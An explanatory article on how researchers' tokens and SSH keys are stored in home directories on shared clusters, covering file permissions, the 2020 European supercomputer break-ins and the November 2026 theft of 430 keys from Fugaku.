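# Plaintext tokens and keys in researchers' home directories on shared clusters

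## How tokens and keys come to lie in home directories, and who can read them

Researchers who train models or run simulations on a shared computing cluster usually keep working credentials there, meaning secrets such as passwords, tokens and private keys that prove identity to a computer system. A typical researcher has SSH private keys for logging in to other machines, a token for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a key for an experiment-tracking service and perhaps access keys for a cloud account. Most of these are stored in plain text files in the researcher's home directory, the personal folder that comes with a cluster account. Anyone who reads such a file can act as the researcher on the outside system, where this access is hard to tell from an ordinary login. A break-in at one institution can therefore spread to others, which is why the theft of 430 private keys from Japan's Fugaku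 supercomputer in November 2026 mattered beyond Fugaku's own users.

### One folder on every machine

A cluster is a group of computers that users treat as one. Its compute nodes do the calculating, and they number anywhere from a few to tens of thousands, according to *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). Users normally connect over the network to a login node, where they manage files, edit code and submit jobs. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, warns its users in *Introduction to HPC* never to run heavy computations on a login node, because everybody else is working on the same machine. A scheduler, most often Slurm, assigns the jobs to compute nodes.

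The home directory is on central storage, and every machine in the cluster mounts it, meaning that it attaches the directory like a local disk. Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, tells users that a file created in the home directory on a login node is available on any compute node. Jobs depend on this to find the researcher's code and settings. A token saved on the login node is therefore immediately available on every machine in the cluster, including hundreds that the researcher will never use.

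Home directories tend to hold small files that last. Tübingen ML Cloud, which runs machine-learning clusters at a German university, deliberately gives them a very low quota and asks users not to put data, results or models there. It offers more temporary storage, but may delete files there that nobody has opened for ten days. RCAC never purges home directories and protects them with snapshots, which are copies of the folder's earlier state. With datasets stored elsewhere, much of what remains in a home directory is configuration files, where programs keep their credentials. A token that a researcher deleted last week may survive in an older snapshot, so deleting the file is no substitute for revoking the token (making it stop working).

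### Why a job needs a secret it can read by itself

Unlike a program on a laptop, a batch job has nobody to prompt for a password. Slurm's submission command exits as soon as the script reaches the scheduler, according to SchedMD's manual page, *sbatch*. The script may then wait in a queue, and when it runs, its output goes to a file instead of a screen. Jagiellonian University's *SLURM Job Scheduler Guide* lists a queue for jobs that run for up to 30 days.

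During those days a training run may have to download a restricted model, report its progress to a tracking service and copy results to cloud storage. Each of those services requires proof of identity, so the program needs a secret it can read without prompting anyone. The secret must also stay valid through the wait in the queue and the whole run, which is a strong practical reason to use a file containing a long-lived credential, one that works for months or until somebody revokes it.

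Operators build services that rely on these files, so carelessness alone does not explain them. The instructions in Tübingen ML Cloud's *galvani storage* for using the cluster's archive have each user generate an access key and enter it into the configuration of a storage program, which saves it in the home directory. The same instructions forbid sharing the key because it contains the user's cluster login information. One of the archive's two network addresses is reachable from anywhere, so a copied key could be used outside Tübingen.

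*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows that automates the step. Before each session, a software component creates the user's home directory on a shared file server if it does not exist yet, and writes a new identity token for the job scheduler HTCondor into it. Every job, including those an AI agent submits on the user's behalf, then carries the user's own identity, which helps with accountability. A new token for each session is also safer than one key that lasts for years, although issuing a new token does not by itself invalidate the old one.

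### Bearer tokens and key pairs

Two sorts of credential turn up again and again in home directories, and they fail differently.

A bearer token is a string that gives access to whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines it as a token that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The program sends the string itself with each request, so it can leak from the file where it is stored, from the connection, or from the receiving server's records. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address because servers are very likely to log the address. Hugging Face tokens and experiment-tracking keys behave as bearer tokens.

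An SSH key pair has a public half, which is stored on each machine the researcher wants to log in to, and a mathematically linked private half, which the researcher keeps. At login, the researcher's software uses the private half to sign data unique to that connection, and the remote machine checks the signature against the public half. According to the manual page *ssh-agent(1)*, private keys never go over the network. Someone who records the exchange, or who breaks into the remote machine and copies the public half, therefore can't use what they obtained to log in to another machine.

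All of this assumes that the private key is stored safely. Many researchers move between clusters, and the convenient way to do so is to keep the private key for the second cluster on the first. If that file is unencrypted, anyone who copies it can produce the signatures too, just as anyone who copies a bearer token can use it.

The owner of a private key can encrypt the file with a passphrase, so that the file alone is not enough to use the key, but a program that uses a bearer token needs the string exactly as the service issued it. Tokens are easier to revoke, because the service that issued a token can cancel it in one place. To revoke an SSH key, somebody has to remove the public half from every machine that accepts it, and often nobody has a list of those machines.

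### File modes and the umask

Whether other people on the cluster can read a token file depends mainly on its file mode. A mode has three digits, which set the permissions for the file's owner, a group of users and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for permission to read, 2 to write and 1 to execute, which for a folder means to enter it. If a file has mode 644, its owner can read and change it (4 + 2) and everyone else can read it. Only the owner can read or change a file with mode 600, and only the owner can enter a folder with mode 700.

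Two settings together determine the mode of a new file. The program that creates the file requests a mode, and the umask, a setting that the program inherits from the user's session, removes permissions from the request. Linux man-pages' *umask(2)* works through the usual case, in which a program requests 666 (everyone may read and write) and the umask has its typical value of 022. Written out in binary, with a 1 for each permission:

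| | Owner | Group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested mode 666 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Umask 022 removes | 000 | 010 | 010 |
| Resulting mode 644 | 110 | 100 | 100 |

The umask has removed write permission for everyone except the owner, but it has left read permission unchanged. If the file holds a token, every other user of the cluster can read it, provided they can traverse every folder above the file.

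A umask can only remove permissions. A program that requests mode 600 for a file gets 600 under either of the common defaults, but if it requests 666, the resulting mode depends on the umask. A umask of 077 makes the file private (mode 600). A umask of 002, which Cenaero gives as the default on the Belgian cluster Lucia, produces mode 664, so members of the file's group can read and change it.

So a token's privacy can depend on one number in the source code of the tool that saved it, as the later example of the Hugging Face token file shows. Tool authors do get this number wrong. In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, the security firm Trail of Bits examined software that connects language models to outside services and found long-term keys in plain text files that any user of the machine could read. One connector, for the design program Figma, saved the user's token with a standard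 function that requests mode 666 unless the programmer specifies otherwise. Much of this was desktop software, and a laptop often has only one user, but the same practice on a cluster exposes the file to many other users.

Whether other users can read a token file also depends on the permissions of the folders above it, which vary a good deal between clusters. MetaCentrum's *How to prevent other users from viewing or copying files* tells users of the Czech national grid that their directories and files typically have mode 755, which lets others view and copy them. NSC's *Who can access my files?* says that the Swedish supercomputer centre creates home directories with mode 700. Other users cannot get past the top folder, so NSC's permissive default umask of 002 hardly matters inside a home directory. A tool that doesn't restrict permissions on the token file it writes would therefore expose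 the token to other users on the Czech system, unless the researcher had tightened the settings, but to no other ordinary user on the Swedish one. UCR HPCC's *File Permission Advice*, from a Californian university cluster, recommends starting with the parent folder because that gives the most protection for the least effort.

Either mode 600 on a file or mode 700 on its folder is enough to keep other users from reading it. It is still worth having both, because researchers open up their home directories, often to let a colleague copy a script, and other users can then read every 644 file inside but not the 600 files. Some researchers compromise by setting the folder to mode 711, which lets others pass through it without listing its contents. That is weak protection for credentials, because common tools save their tokens under file names that anyone can look up.

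*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how the administrator account at MIT Lincoln Laboratory owns each home directory, so users cannot change the permissions of their own top folder. A modified operating system also enforces a mask much like a umask of 007, which users cannot override even by changing a file's mode. Users share files through approved project groups. Few other measures would protect researchers from a badly written tool without requiring them to know about it.

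### Who might read the files

File modes keep out other users of the cluster, who may be students or collaborators with accounts, or outsiders who have stolen somebody's login. Prout and colleagues note that cluster users often come from several organisations with different rules and goals. Guo and colleagues add that file permissions and the operating system's enforcement of privileges are often the only boundary between users.

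An intruder with root, the administrator account of a Unix machine, can reach more files because ordinary file modes do not restrict that account. Root on a single workstation exposes the files on that workstation, but Guo and colleagues warn that root on one compute node of a cluster may be equivalent to root on all of them, depending on the configuration. Most cluster file systems also rely on the machines that mount them to enforce permissions, so a rogue machine that manages to mount the storage has complete control of everything on it. A single flaw that gives an intruder root can therefore expose every researcher's keys.

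Malicious code running as the researcher does not depend on such a flaw. It may arrive in a software package that the researcher installs for ordinary reasons. It then runs under the researcher's account, and mode 600 lets any program running under the owner's account read the file. Clusters are prone to this. Prout and colleagues observe that nearly all their users write code, though few are programmers by training, and that many have to run large open-source frameworks not designed for shared clusters. Trail of Bits describes malware that searches the predictable places where tools keep their keys.

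These roles can change during a break-in. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can do anything in that account that malicious code running there could, but has only an ordinary user's access to other accounts until they find a flaw that gives them root access.

| Protection | Another user of the cluster | Intruder with root | Malicious code running as the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| File mode 600 | Cannot read the file | No effect | No effect |
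| Disk encryption, system running | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Passphrase on an SSH private key | A copied file is useless without the passphrase | Same for a copied file, but root can use a key that the owner has unlocked | Same for a copied file, but the code can use a key that the owner has unlocked |
| Expiry | A copied credential stops working | A copied credential stops working, but root can read its replacement | A copied credential stops working, but the code can read its replacement |

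Disk encryption seems poorly suited here because it addresses a different threat. Red Hat's *Encrypting block devices by using LUKS*, a manual for the standard Linux method, states that encryption protects data only while the system is off. Once the system is on, the files are available to anyone with access to them. Encryption therefore helps when a disk leaves the building, but a cluster's storage is meant to be on all the time.

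A passphrase gives more protection, though how much more depends on its strength, as the Fugaku theft showed. It is also awkward for unattended work, since somebody has to type it. Researchers get round this with a key agent, a program that holds the unlocked key in memory and signs on request. According to the agent's manual page, the connection to it is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user", which includes malicious code running as the researcher. A copy of a short-lived credential is useful for less time, although expiry doesn't stop anyone from reading it.

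### Environment variables

The usual alternative to a credential file is an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes to any program it starts. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) describes a special file for each running program that shows the environment it started with, subject to an access check. According to Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, a reader passes this check if their user and group identities match the program's, or if they hold a particular administrative privilege that root normally has.

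Other users of the cluster therefore cannot read the variable, but root and malicious code running as the researcher can. Malicious code inside a package that the job loads does not need the special file, because it already has the job's environment. Having a program delete the variable after use does not help much, since the special file does not reflect later changes.

An environment variable has roughly the protection of a file with mode 600. Unlike a file, it can't be exposed by a loose umask, and it disappears when the program ends. But the value has to come from somewhere, and a researcher who sets it in a job script or shell startup file has written the secret into the home directory, where that file's mode determines who can read it.

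Typing a secret as part of a command can expose it even if the researcher's home directory is closed. Prout and colleagues note that users of a shared system can by default see one another's running programs, including their command lines. MIT Lincoln Laboratory hides this information, but on a cluster that has kept the default, any other user can read a token in a command line while the program is running.

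## SSH keys and the 2020 break-ins at European supercomputers

In May 2020, computing centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland closed more than a dozen research machines to their users within about a week. Intruders had been using researchers' SSH credentials to move from one centre to the next. If a researcher kept the private key for one cluster in their home directory on another, an intruder who got into that directory could use the key to log in to the first cluster.

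### The files around a private key

Logging in with an SSH key involves two checks. First, the remote machine proves its identity with its own key pair. The researcher's software compares the machine's public key with the copy it saved on an earlier visit. On a first visit there is no copy, so the software prompts the researcher to approve the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key. This check makes it hard for an impostor on the network to pose as the remote machine. That machine then checks the researcher's signature against the public keys in a file, usually named authorized_keys, in the researcher's home directory there.

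Nobody enters the account's password during any of this. Changing the password after a break-in therefore does nothing about a stolen private key.

Two files stored beside a private key often list the machines that accept it, which the key file itself does not. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, a talk about the 2020 incidents, calls these files "the answer to a villain's prayer". SSH saves the public keys of remote machines in known_hosts, which becomes a list of every machine the researcher has connected to from that account. In config, researchers keep shortcuts that record the name of a remote machine, their username there, which private key to use, and the gateway to a machine behind a firewall. An intruder who copies the whole folder may get the key, the address and the username together.

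After a wave of break-ins in 2004, Schechter, Jung and colleagues, in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, measured how many machines an attacker could reach by following the lists in known_hosts files. Logs at one victim had shown SSH connections to the listed machines starting immediately after the attacker read the file. Administrators and individual users ran a collection script on 173 machines, which covered 2,477 accounts and 12,035 different destinations. Without such a list, an attacker has to probe addresses to find machines that run SSH. Each valid entry replaces between 10 and 2,000 probes, and probing on that scale tends to set off alarms. Starting from a typical machine, an attacker who could break into each machine on the way could reach more than a hundred others in two steps and about 2,000 in three.

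Just 5% of the users accounted for most of this reach, with entries for over three quarters of the destinations. Of the 447 private keys the script found, 276 (61.7%) had no passphrase. The participants were volunteers and the data are about two decades old, so the percentage is a poor guide to current habits.

Schechter and colleagues proposed storing each name in known_hosts as a hash, a scrambled value that software can compute from the name but cannot easily reverse. SSH can still check whether the file contains a machine that the user asks for, but an intruder who opens the file sees no names. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, adopted the idea. Hashing gives only partial protection. IPv4, the older type of internet address, has only about four billion possible addresses, so an attacker can hash them all and look for matches against the simplest version of the scheme.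 The names in config also remain readable.

### The shutdowns of May 2020

EPCC, the University of Edinburgh centre that ran Britain's national research supercomputer ARCHER, closed it to users on Monday 11 May. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) report in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that the manufacturer, Cray/HPE, had recognised traces of an exploit that another site had warned it about. Davenport says the warning went from the Jülich research centre in Germany to Cray's German branch, then to its British branch, then to Edinburgh, and counts this among the failures of international communication. Jobs already running or queued on ARCHER continued while users were locked out, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020).

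Five German university clusters in the bwHPC network closed on the same day, according to *UK's Archer supercomputer hacked to mine crypto* (Tyson, 2020). Later that week the Leibniz computing centre in Bavaria reported an incident. Jülich shut down three systems and the Technical University in Dresden shut down its Taurus cluster, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cites posts by the Spiegel journalist Patrick Beuth, who counted at least nine attacked supercomputers in Germany, six of them offline. CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, also cut off outside access. Its director, Thomas Schulthess, told SecurityWeek that staff were investigating "the illegal access to the centre".

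On 15 May 2020 the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, published an advisory on two incidents. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) quotes its central finding: "The attacker is hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials." Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reports that the attackers logged in from three compromised networks, one in Poland and two in China. In the second incident they left a small program that opened a session with root privileges and another that removed their traces from the logs.

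Root access would explain how the intruders could keep moving between centres. An intruder who arrived with one researcher's key could use it to collect keys to other centres from every home directory on the system. An anonymous administrator of a British research cluster described this cycle on the discussion site Slashdot two days before the advisory, in a post that Cado Security reproduces. According to the post, users had left private keys without passphrases, and the intruders used those keys to move between systems, gained root on some of them and searched there for more keys. The post is weak evidence because it is anonymous, but it gave two internet addresses that EGI published only on the Friday, so the writer had probably seen a real investigation.

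Furnass (2020) is more cautious, writing in the University of Sheffield guidance *Securely accessing remote Linux machines* that it "appears" that researchers' stolen SSH keys helped the attackers "in part". This caution is reasonable because the "SSH credentials" mentioned in the advisory could include passwords as well as keys.

ARCHER's security incident lasted until 21 May. EPCC reset all user passwords and keys, changed the administrators' credentials, restored the machine's local file systems to their state before the break-in and scanned the other file systems for compromised files. Every user had to reset their password and upload a new SSH key, so self-service account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, then fell to 1,633 in June.

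### Eleven days at the University of Bath

Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist, became incident commander at the University of Bath. The university's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users, half of them students, and 3,000 processor cores, compared with about 120,000 on ARCHER. Researchers start on a university cluster and move on to larger machines, and the heaviest users get accounts on as many as they can. A small cluster's most active users are therefore the most likely to connect it to a national machine.

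| Time, May 2020 | Event at Bath |
|---|---|
| Monday 11, 23:23 | The cluster's manager, on paternity leave, forwards a warning about ARCHER to the system administrator |
| Tuesday 12, 16:16 | The IT security manager reports that one account has onward access to Balena |
| Tuesday 12, 18:07 | Davenport authorises a temporary stop on outgoing access |
| Wednesday 13, 14:40 | The administrator concludes that intruders have compromised Balena |
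| Wednesday 13, 15:27 | The administrator tells users that Balena is offline |
| Wednesday 13, 22:06 | Staff of the regional supercomputer Isambard suggest disabling all SSH keys |
| Friday 22, 15:19 | Balena returns to service |

Less than a day after the discovery of the one account with onward access, Bath concluded that somebody had broken into its Balena cluster. On the evening of 12 May, the administrator had seen no sign that anyone had obtained root, but that assessment no longer held less than a day later. Bath believed that the intruders had come by "leapfrogging" from other centres where its users had accounts. One such account can be enough if the intruder then finds a way to get root.

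Isambard's staff gave their advice because the attack had probably spread through SSH keys. Davenport noted that doing this to everyone would cause "significant user friction", and the surge of requests at ARCHER supports this. Isambard's operators found no evidence of a break-in on their machine but scrambled passwords and forced key changes anyway, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

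Deleting every public key on Balena would also have stopped stolen keys from opening only Balena itself. Private keys stored there would still have opened other clusters until those clusters deleted the matching public keys. The next morning, Davenport asked whether to invalidate all keys and passwords or only those on Balena. The decision that followed concerned passwords. People logged in to Balena with their university passwords, and intruders might have installed a program to capture them, although Bath found no evidence of one. The university made people who had been active on the cluster between 3 and 15 May choose new passwords. Davenport decided against a reset for all 25,000 users, with online examinations due to start on 18 May.

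Administrators at Bath could not have identified the dangerous keys. A cluster has the public key of each researcher who logs in with one, but Davenport points out that its administrators cannot tell whether the researcher protected the matching private key, or even which machine it is on. They can inspect private keys in home directories on their own cluster, as administrators did for Schechter and colleagues, but many of those keys give access to machines elsewhere. The administrators who can find an unprotected key therefore often do not run the system it endangers. A centre can require passphrases, but it has no technical means of checking keys that its users keep at other institutions.

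Bath reopened Balena without knowing how the intruders had obtained root. The team updated the existing version of the operating system instead of moving to the next one, since neither was certain to close the hole. Davenport concludes that SSH suited a world where attackers were outside, perhaps listening on the network, and that it does not suit the present one. This fits the 2020 break-ins, because encrypting the connection does not help when the intruder is already on the machine that holds the key.

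### Cryptocurrency mining or camouflage

Most press reports gave cryptocurrency mining as the motive. Supercomputers are an obvious target for mining because it turns processing time into money, and EGI wrote in its advisory that a group was attacking academic centres "for CPU mining purposes". ZDNet gave this explanation in the headline of its 16 May story, *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, but acknowledged that none of the centres it named had published any details about the intrusions.

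Official statements made narrower claims about mining. On 20 May, EGI (2020) wrote that mining malware had affected facilities "in some instances" and that it had no evidence of attacks on its own federation's data centres. The University of Edinburgh called reports of mining at ARCHER incorrect, in a statement quoted by The Block. On 29 May, *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (INCIBE, 2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still described attackers mining the cryptocurrency Monero across nearly a dozen sites and did not mention Edinburgh's denial.

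Davenport and others thought the mining story "might well be camouflage", but Davenport's talk offers no positive evidence for another motive. Bath had found signs of preparatory work by 19 May but could not tell whether the intruders had taken anything.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating EGI's two incidents as one. Cado Security links the mining-server traffic to the first incident, and the root program and log cleaner to the second. The warning that Bath received from another British site late on 13 May described the second set of tools. Its checksum for the log cleaner (a code that identifies a file's exact contents) matches the one in Cado Security's list, so at least one British intrusion was probably part of the second incident. If there was mining at some sites but not at ARCHER, EGI's statement and Edinburgh's could both be correct.

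It is less clear whether one group was behind all the attacks. Cado Security thought the two incidents were linked because attackers in both had logged in from the same machine in Kraków, and a mining server shared a security certificate with a machine on one of the Chinese networks. EGI said the incidents "may or may not be correlated". The Kraków logins do not prove that one group was responsible, because separate intruders can use the same compromised machine. The Chinese addresses do not identify the attackers' nationality, though the anonymous British administrator hinted that they did. Cado Security describes those networks as compromised too, so the attackers may have connected through them from elsewhere.

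The flaw that gave the intruders root is also unknown. The same administrator suggested it was possibly a Linux bug from 2019, and Davenport wrote in 2026 that people without access to classified information still did not know what it was. The evidence is much stronger for the break-ins themselves, which EPCC and Bath both confirmed, and for the use of stolen SSH credentials to move between centres.

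### Asking for a password as well as a key

When ARCHER reopened, users needed both a password and a key, so a copied key file was no longer enough to log in. Queen Mary University of London introduced the same rule in response to the 2020 attacks and tells its users to keep private keys on their workstations, not on servers.

British research-computing staff discussed two-factor authentication at a meeting on 26 May 2020, and some asked whether it was an overreaction that would hinder research. HPC-UK's notes describe it as a reasonable way to limit attackers' movement between systems, since many researchers have several accounts, and add that American centres already used it widely. The main difficulty was automation, because workflow programs and large data transfers need to reuse an SSH connection without someone present to authenticate each time. The staff considered placing the machines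 that run such programs inside the cluster's security perimeter, and using SSH certificates, which can expire automatically.

Neither measure stops an intruder who controls a machine the researcher is using. A researcher can keep the private key on a laptop and let a cluster pass signing requests back to the laptop's key agent, but Schechter and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the intermediate machine can then send requests too. An intruder who has replaced the cluster's SSH program can also capture passwords.

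### Earlier and later cases

Password capture was central to the intrusions of 2003–2005, which reached TeraGrid, a network of American supercomputing centres. Nixon's *Our Current Threat Environment* (2013) counts more than 1,000 compromised sites in 18 months and reports that a court convicted a 16-year-old in six cases. Singer's *tempting fate*, a first-hand account from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, describes an intruder who collected passwords at other sites with a doctored SSH program and entered the San Diego systems through a collaborator's account. The intruder later exploited a badly configured file server to add public keys to users' authorized_keys files, and could then return without anyone's password.

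In 2011 investigators traced a break-in at the University of Oslo's cluster Titan to the account of a user from a European astrophysics facility, which itself had many compromised machines. Nixon, who worked on the case, helped find three or four similarly compromised large astrophysics sites before investigators ran out of leads. Nixon attributed 90% of incidents in the research-computing community to stolen or weak SSH credentials but did not give the counts behind the figure.

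The University of Tokyo disclosed a similar breach on 10 March 2026. According to Botcrawl's *University of Tokyo Data Breach Confirmed After Attackers Use Stolen Researcher Credentials*, attackers broke into an outside server used by a collaborating researcher, then logged in to a Tokyo laboratory server with that researcher's account. From there they tried to reach other systems inside and outside the university. The university detected suspicious traffic and disconnected the laboratory server, which it used for work on publicly available data. When it published the notice, it had not confirmed any leak of personal or confidential information. Botcrawl refers only to compromised credentials, which could mean a stored SSH key or a password.

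## The theft of 430 private keys from Japan's Fugaku in November 2026

Intruders were active in the internal network of Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, from 10 to 13 November 2026. They collected 430 SSH private keys that researchers had stored in their home directories, and 233 of them had no passphrase. The keys were for machines and services outside Fugaku, including other institutions' supercomputers, so the break-in could have spread from centre to centre as the European break-ins did in 2020. Fugaku's operator, the research institute RIKEN, has published the number of keys and the number with passphrases, so it is possible to estimate how much protection the passphrases gave.

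RIKEN issued reports on 16 and 20 November and presented a third to an education ministry committee on 3 December. In the third report, RIKEN corrected what it had said in the first about how the intruders got in.

### From a public status page to the home directories

Fugaku is in Kobe and has been in full operation since March 2021. Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) describes it as a key foundation for simulations used in scientific research and in developing industrial and military technologies. Fugaku is also the core of HPCI, a network that links the computing systems of Japanese universities and research institutes, so a Fugaku user may well have accounts on several of those systems.

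The intruders started from a public web page that showed Fugaku's operating status. From there they entered the internal network that staff use to run the machine and tampered with several servers. *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news site's account of the first report, says RIKEN found malicious programs on some of the servers. RIKEN was then still investigating the method, but its list of remedies included fixing "the exploited software vulnerability".

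By December RIKEN had dropped that explanation. It told the ministry's committee that the intruders had exploited a combination of separate settings, not a software flaw, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026). Installing the latest updates would therefore not have kept them out. RIKEN (2021) had listed regular vulnerability scans among Fugaku's protections in a security white paper. Such scans mainly look for known flaws and can easily miss a combination of settings that each look acceptable. RIKEN has not published the settings, so other centres cannot yet check whether they have the same combination.

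A stolen administrator key is the likeliest explanation for how the intruders could read researchers' files, which a path from a status page to an internal server does not explain by itself. The education minister, Yoshihiro Seki, told reporters on 17 November that somebody had taken a key giving administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku. 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026) reports that the ministry had learned this from RIKEN on 14 November. RIKEN has not confirmed that the intruders reached the home directories this way. If they did, file modes would not have stopped them, because root can read files regardless of their mode.

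The intruders also reached the user authentication system's records. RIKEN first reported the possible exposure of names, email addresses and user IDs for up to 4,222 Fugaku users. After analysing the logs again, partly with AI, it found that the intruders had accessed the addresses, affiliations and phone numbers those users had entered at registration. The records included the type of identity document each person had used, but RIKEN has found no leak of the documents themselves.

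RIKYU, a supercomputer that RIKEN built for developing AI for science, had been in full operation for less than a month when the intrusion began. The authentication system also held records of RIKYU's users, and the intruders may have taken the names and email addresses of up to 375 of them. RIKEN's announcements refer to unauthorised access to both Fugaku and RIKYU, but the published details for RIKYU cover only these names and addresses. All 430 keys came from home directories on Fugaku.

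### Reading the figure of 430

RIKEN found traces of somebody collecting and moving the keys, which is slightly weaker evidence than a record of the files leaving Fugaku. It also found that the intruders had used some of the credentials to try to connect to other systems. Those attempts don't prove that copies of the keys left Fugaku, because an intruder could have connected from one of its own servers. RIKEN has nevertheless decided to treat all 430 keys as leaked, which is the only safe assumption because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner wouldn't notice.

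The 233 keys without a passphrase make up about 54% of the total. Anyone with a copy of one could use it to log in to any machine that still accepted the key and required no other authentication. The intruder would also need to know which machine to try, but the SSH files stored beside a key often list the likely ones. Some of the 233 may no longer have worked, and RIKEN has not said how many were still valid.

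The share of keys without a passphrase is a little lower than the 61.7% that Schechter and colleagues found two decades earlier, but the two samples are too different to show a trend. Even so, more than half of the keys taken from a national supercomputer in 2026 had no protection beyond the file system.

If each of the 430 keys belonged to a different person, the thefts affected about one in ten of the 4,222 users. The number of owners is probably lower, because one researcher may have stored several keys. The number of machines at risk could be higher or lower than 430, because one key may open several machines and several keys may open the same machine.

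The count may also leave out other kinds of credential. RIKEN's first report said the exposed files included access keys, which programs use to control cloud services. The second report divided all 430 credentials into private keys with and without a passphrase. A cloud access key normally has no passphrase, so either RIKEN counted any access keys among the 233 without one, or it has not published a figure for them. It would be more worrying if they were left out, because every stolen access key would be usable immediately.

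### What a passphrase is worth after the theft

The other 197 keys had passphrases, which made them harder for a thief to use but not useless. An attacker who has the encrypted file can guess passphrases on their own computers, so no server can detect the guesses or block the account after too many failures. The only limits are the number of guesses needed and the time each one takes.

OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, deliberately makes each guess slow. When a researcher sets a passphrase, the program goes through these steps:

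1. It generates a random value called a salt and stores it unencrypted in the key file.
2. It hashes the passphrase and the salt, then feeds both into a version of bcrypt, a function that its designers made slow on purpose.
3. It repeats the bcrypt step for a set number of rounds. Each round takes its salt from the previous round's output, so nobody can skip ahead.
4. It combines the outputs of all the rounds into an encryption key, and encrypts the private half of the SSH key with it.

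To unlock the file, OpenSSH repeats the calculation with the passphrase the user types and decrypts the contents. The encrypted part begins with a random number written twice. If the two copies match after decryption, the passphrase was right. An attacker's program tests each guess the same way.

The salt prevents an attacker from preparing one table of answers and using it on every stolen key, so each of the 197 files must be attacked separately, even if two researchers chose the same passphrase. The number of rounds determines how long each guess takes. OpenSSH used 16 rounds by default for years, and newer versions use 24, which makes each guess take 50% longer. The owner barely notices, because unlocking a key still takes a fraction of a second, but the extra time adds up for an attacker making billions of guesses.

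If a passphrase is chosen at random from N equally likely possibilities, an attacker who tests g guesses a second will need N ÷ (2g) seconds on average to find it, because the search covers about half the possibilities on average. The table below assumes that one high-end graphics card can test 3,000 guesses a second against a key with 16 rounds, and that 100 cards are 100 times as fast. These are round numbers for illustration, and real speeds depend on the hardware and software.

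The last column covers an older file format, which OpenSSH used by default for most keys until 2018. This format derives the encryption key with a single pass of a fast hash function, and users can't increase the number of passes. The column is based on an assumed rate of a billion guesses a second on one card.

| Passphrase | Possibilities | 16 rounds, one card | 16 rounds, 100 cards | Older format, one card |
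|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the million most common passwords | 1 million | 3 minutes | 2 seconds | Under a second |
| Eight random lowercase letters | 209 billion | 13 months | 4 days | 2 minutes |
| Eight random letters, digits and symbols | 6.1 quadrillion | 32,000 years | 320 years | 5 weeks |
| Five random words from a list of 7,776 | 28 quintillion | 150 million years | 1.5 million years | 450 years |

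The choice of passphrase matters far more than the number of rounds. Doubling the rounds doubles the attacker's work, while one more random lowercase letter multiplies it by 26 and one more random word by 7,776. No practical number of rounds can protect a common password. At the assumed speed, one card could try the million most common passwords against all 197 Fugaku keys in about 18 hours.

Most people don't choose passphrases at random, so the second and third rows are more optimistic than they look. Guessing programs make early attempts at patterns such as a familiar word with a capital letter, a year and an exclamation mark added, even if the result looks random. The time to find a passphrase therefore depends on how soon the program reaches it, not on how many strings of that length exist.

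The older format is a particular concern on a research machine, where people may keep the same key for a decade. Updating OpenSSH does not convert existing files, so a key from 2016 keeps its weaker protection until the owner saves it again in the new format, for example when changing the passphrase. RIKEN has not published the formats or round numbers of the 197 keys, and it cannot tell how strong the passphrases are without trying to guess them.

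So the 197 keys probably range from some that an attacker could unlock within hours to others that are practically impossible to unlock. Their owners could not safely wait to find out which they had. Choosing a stronger passphrase after the theft does not help, because the stolen copy still opens with the old one. A good passphrase gives the owner more time to revoke the key, and RIKEN asked the owners of both kinds to revoke theirs.

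### The days before users knew

| Time, November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 | The intrusion begins |
| Thursday 12 | RIKEN and its maintenance contractor detect suspicious traffic and start to investigate |
| Friday 13, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the intrusion |
| Friday 13, 20:59 | RIKEN reports it to the education ministry |
| Friday 13, 22:07 | RIKEN isolates the system the intruders came through |
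| Saturday 14, 04:30 | RIKEN takes Fugaku out of service and cuts off outside access |
| Saturday 14, 20:20 | RIKEN replaces the administrative keys |
| Sunday 15, 10:51 | RIKEN informs the institutions in HPCI |
| Sunday 15, 16:18 | RIKEN emails users, stops all computing jobs and cancels every user's public login key |

After confirming the intrusion, RIKEN took about 12 hours to shut down Fugaku and almost 48 hours to tell its users. The shutdown delay matters more for Fugaku itself, but the delay in telling users matters more for the stolen keys, because owners won't know to revoke a key until they learn it was taken. By Sunday afternoon, the intruders could have had some of the keys for five days. Even the other HPCI institutions, whose machines were plausible targets, waited about 42 hours to be told.

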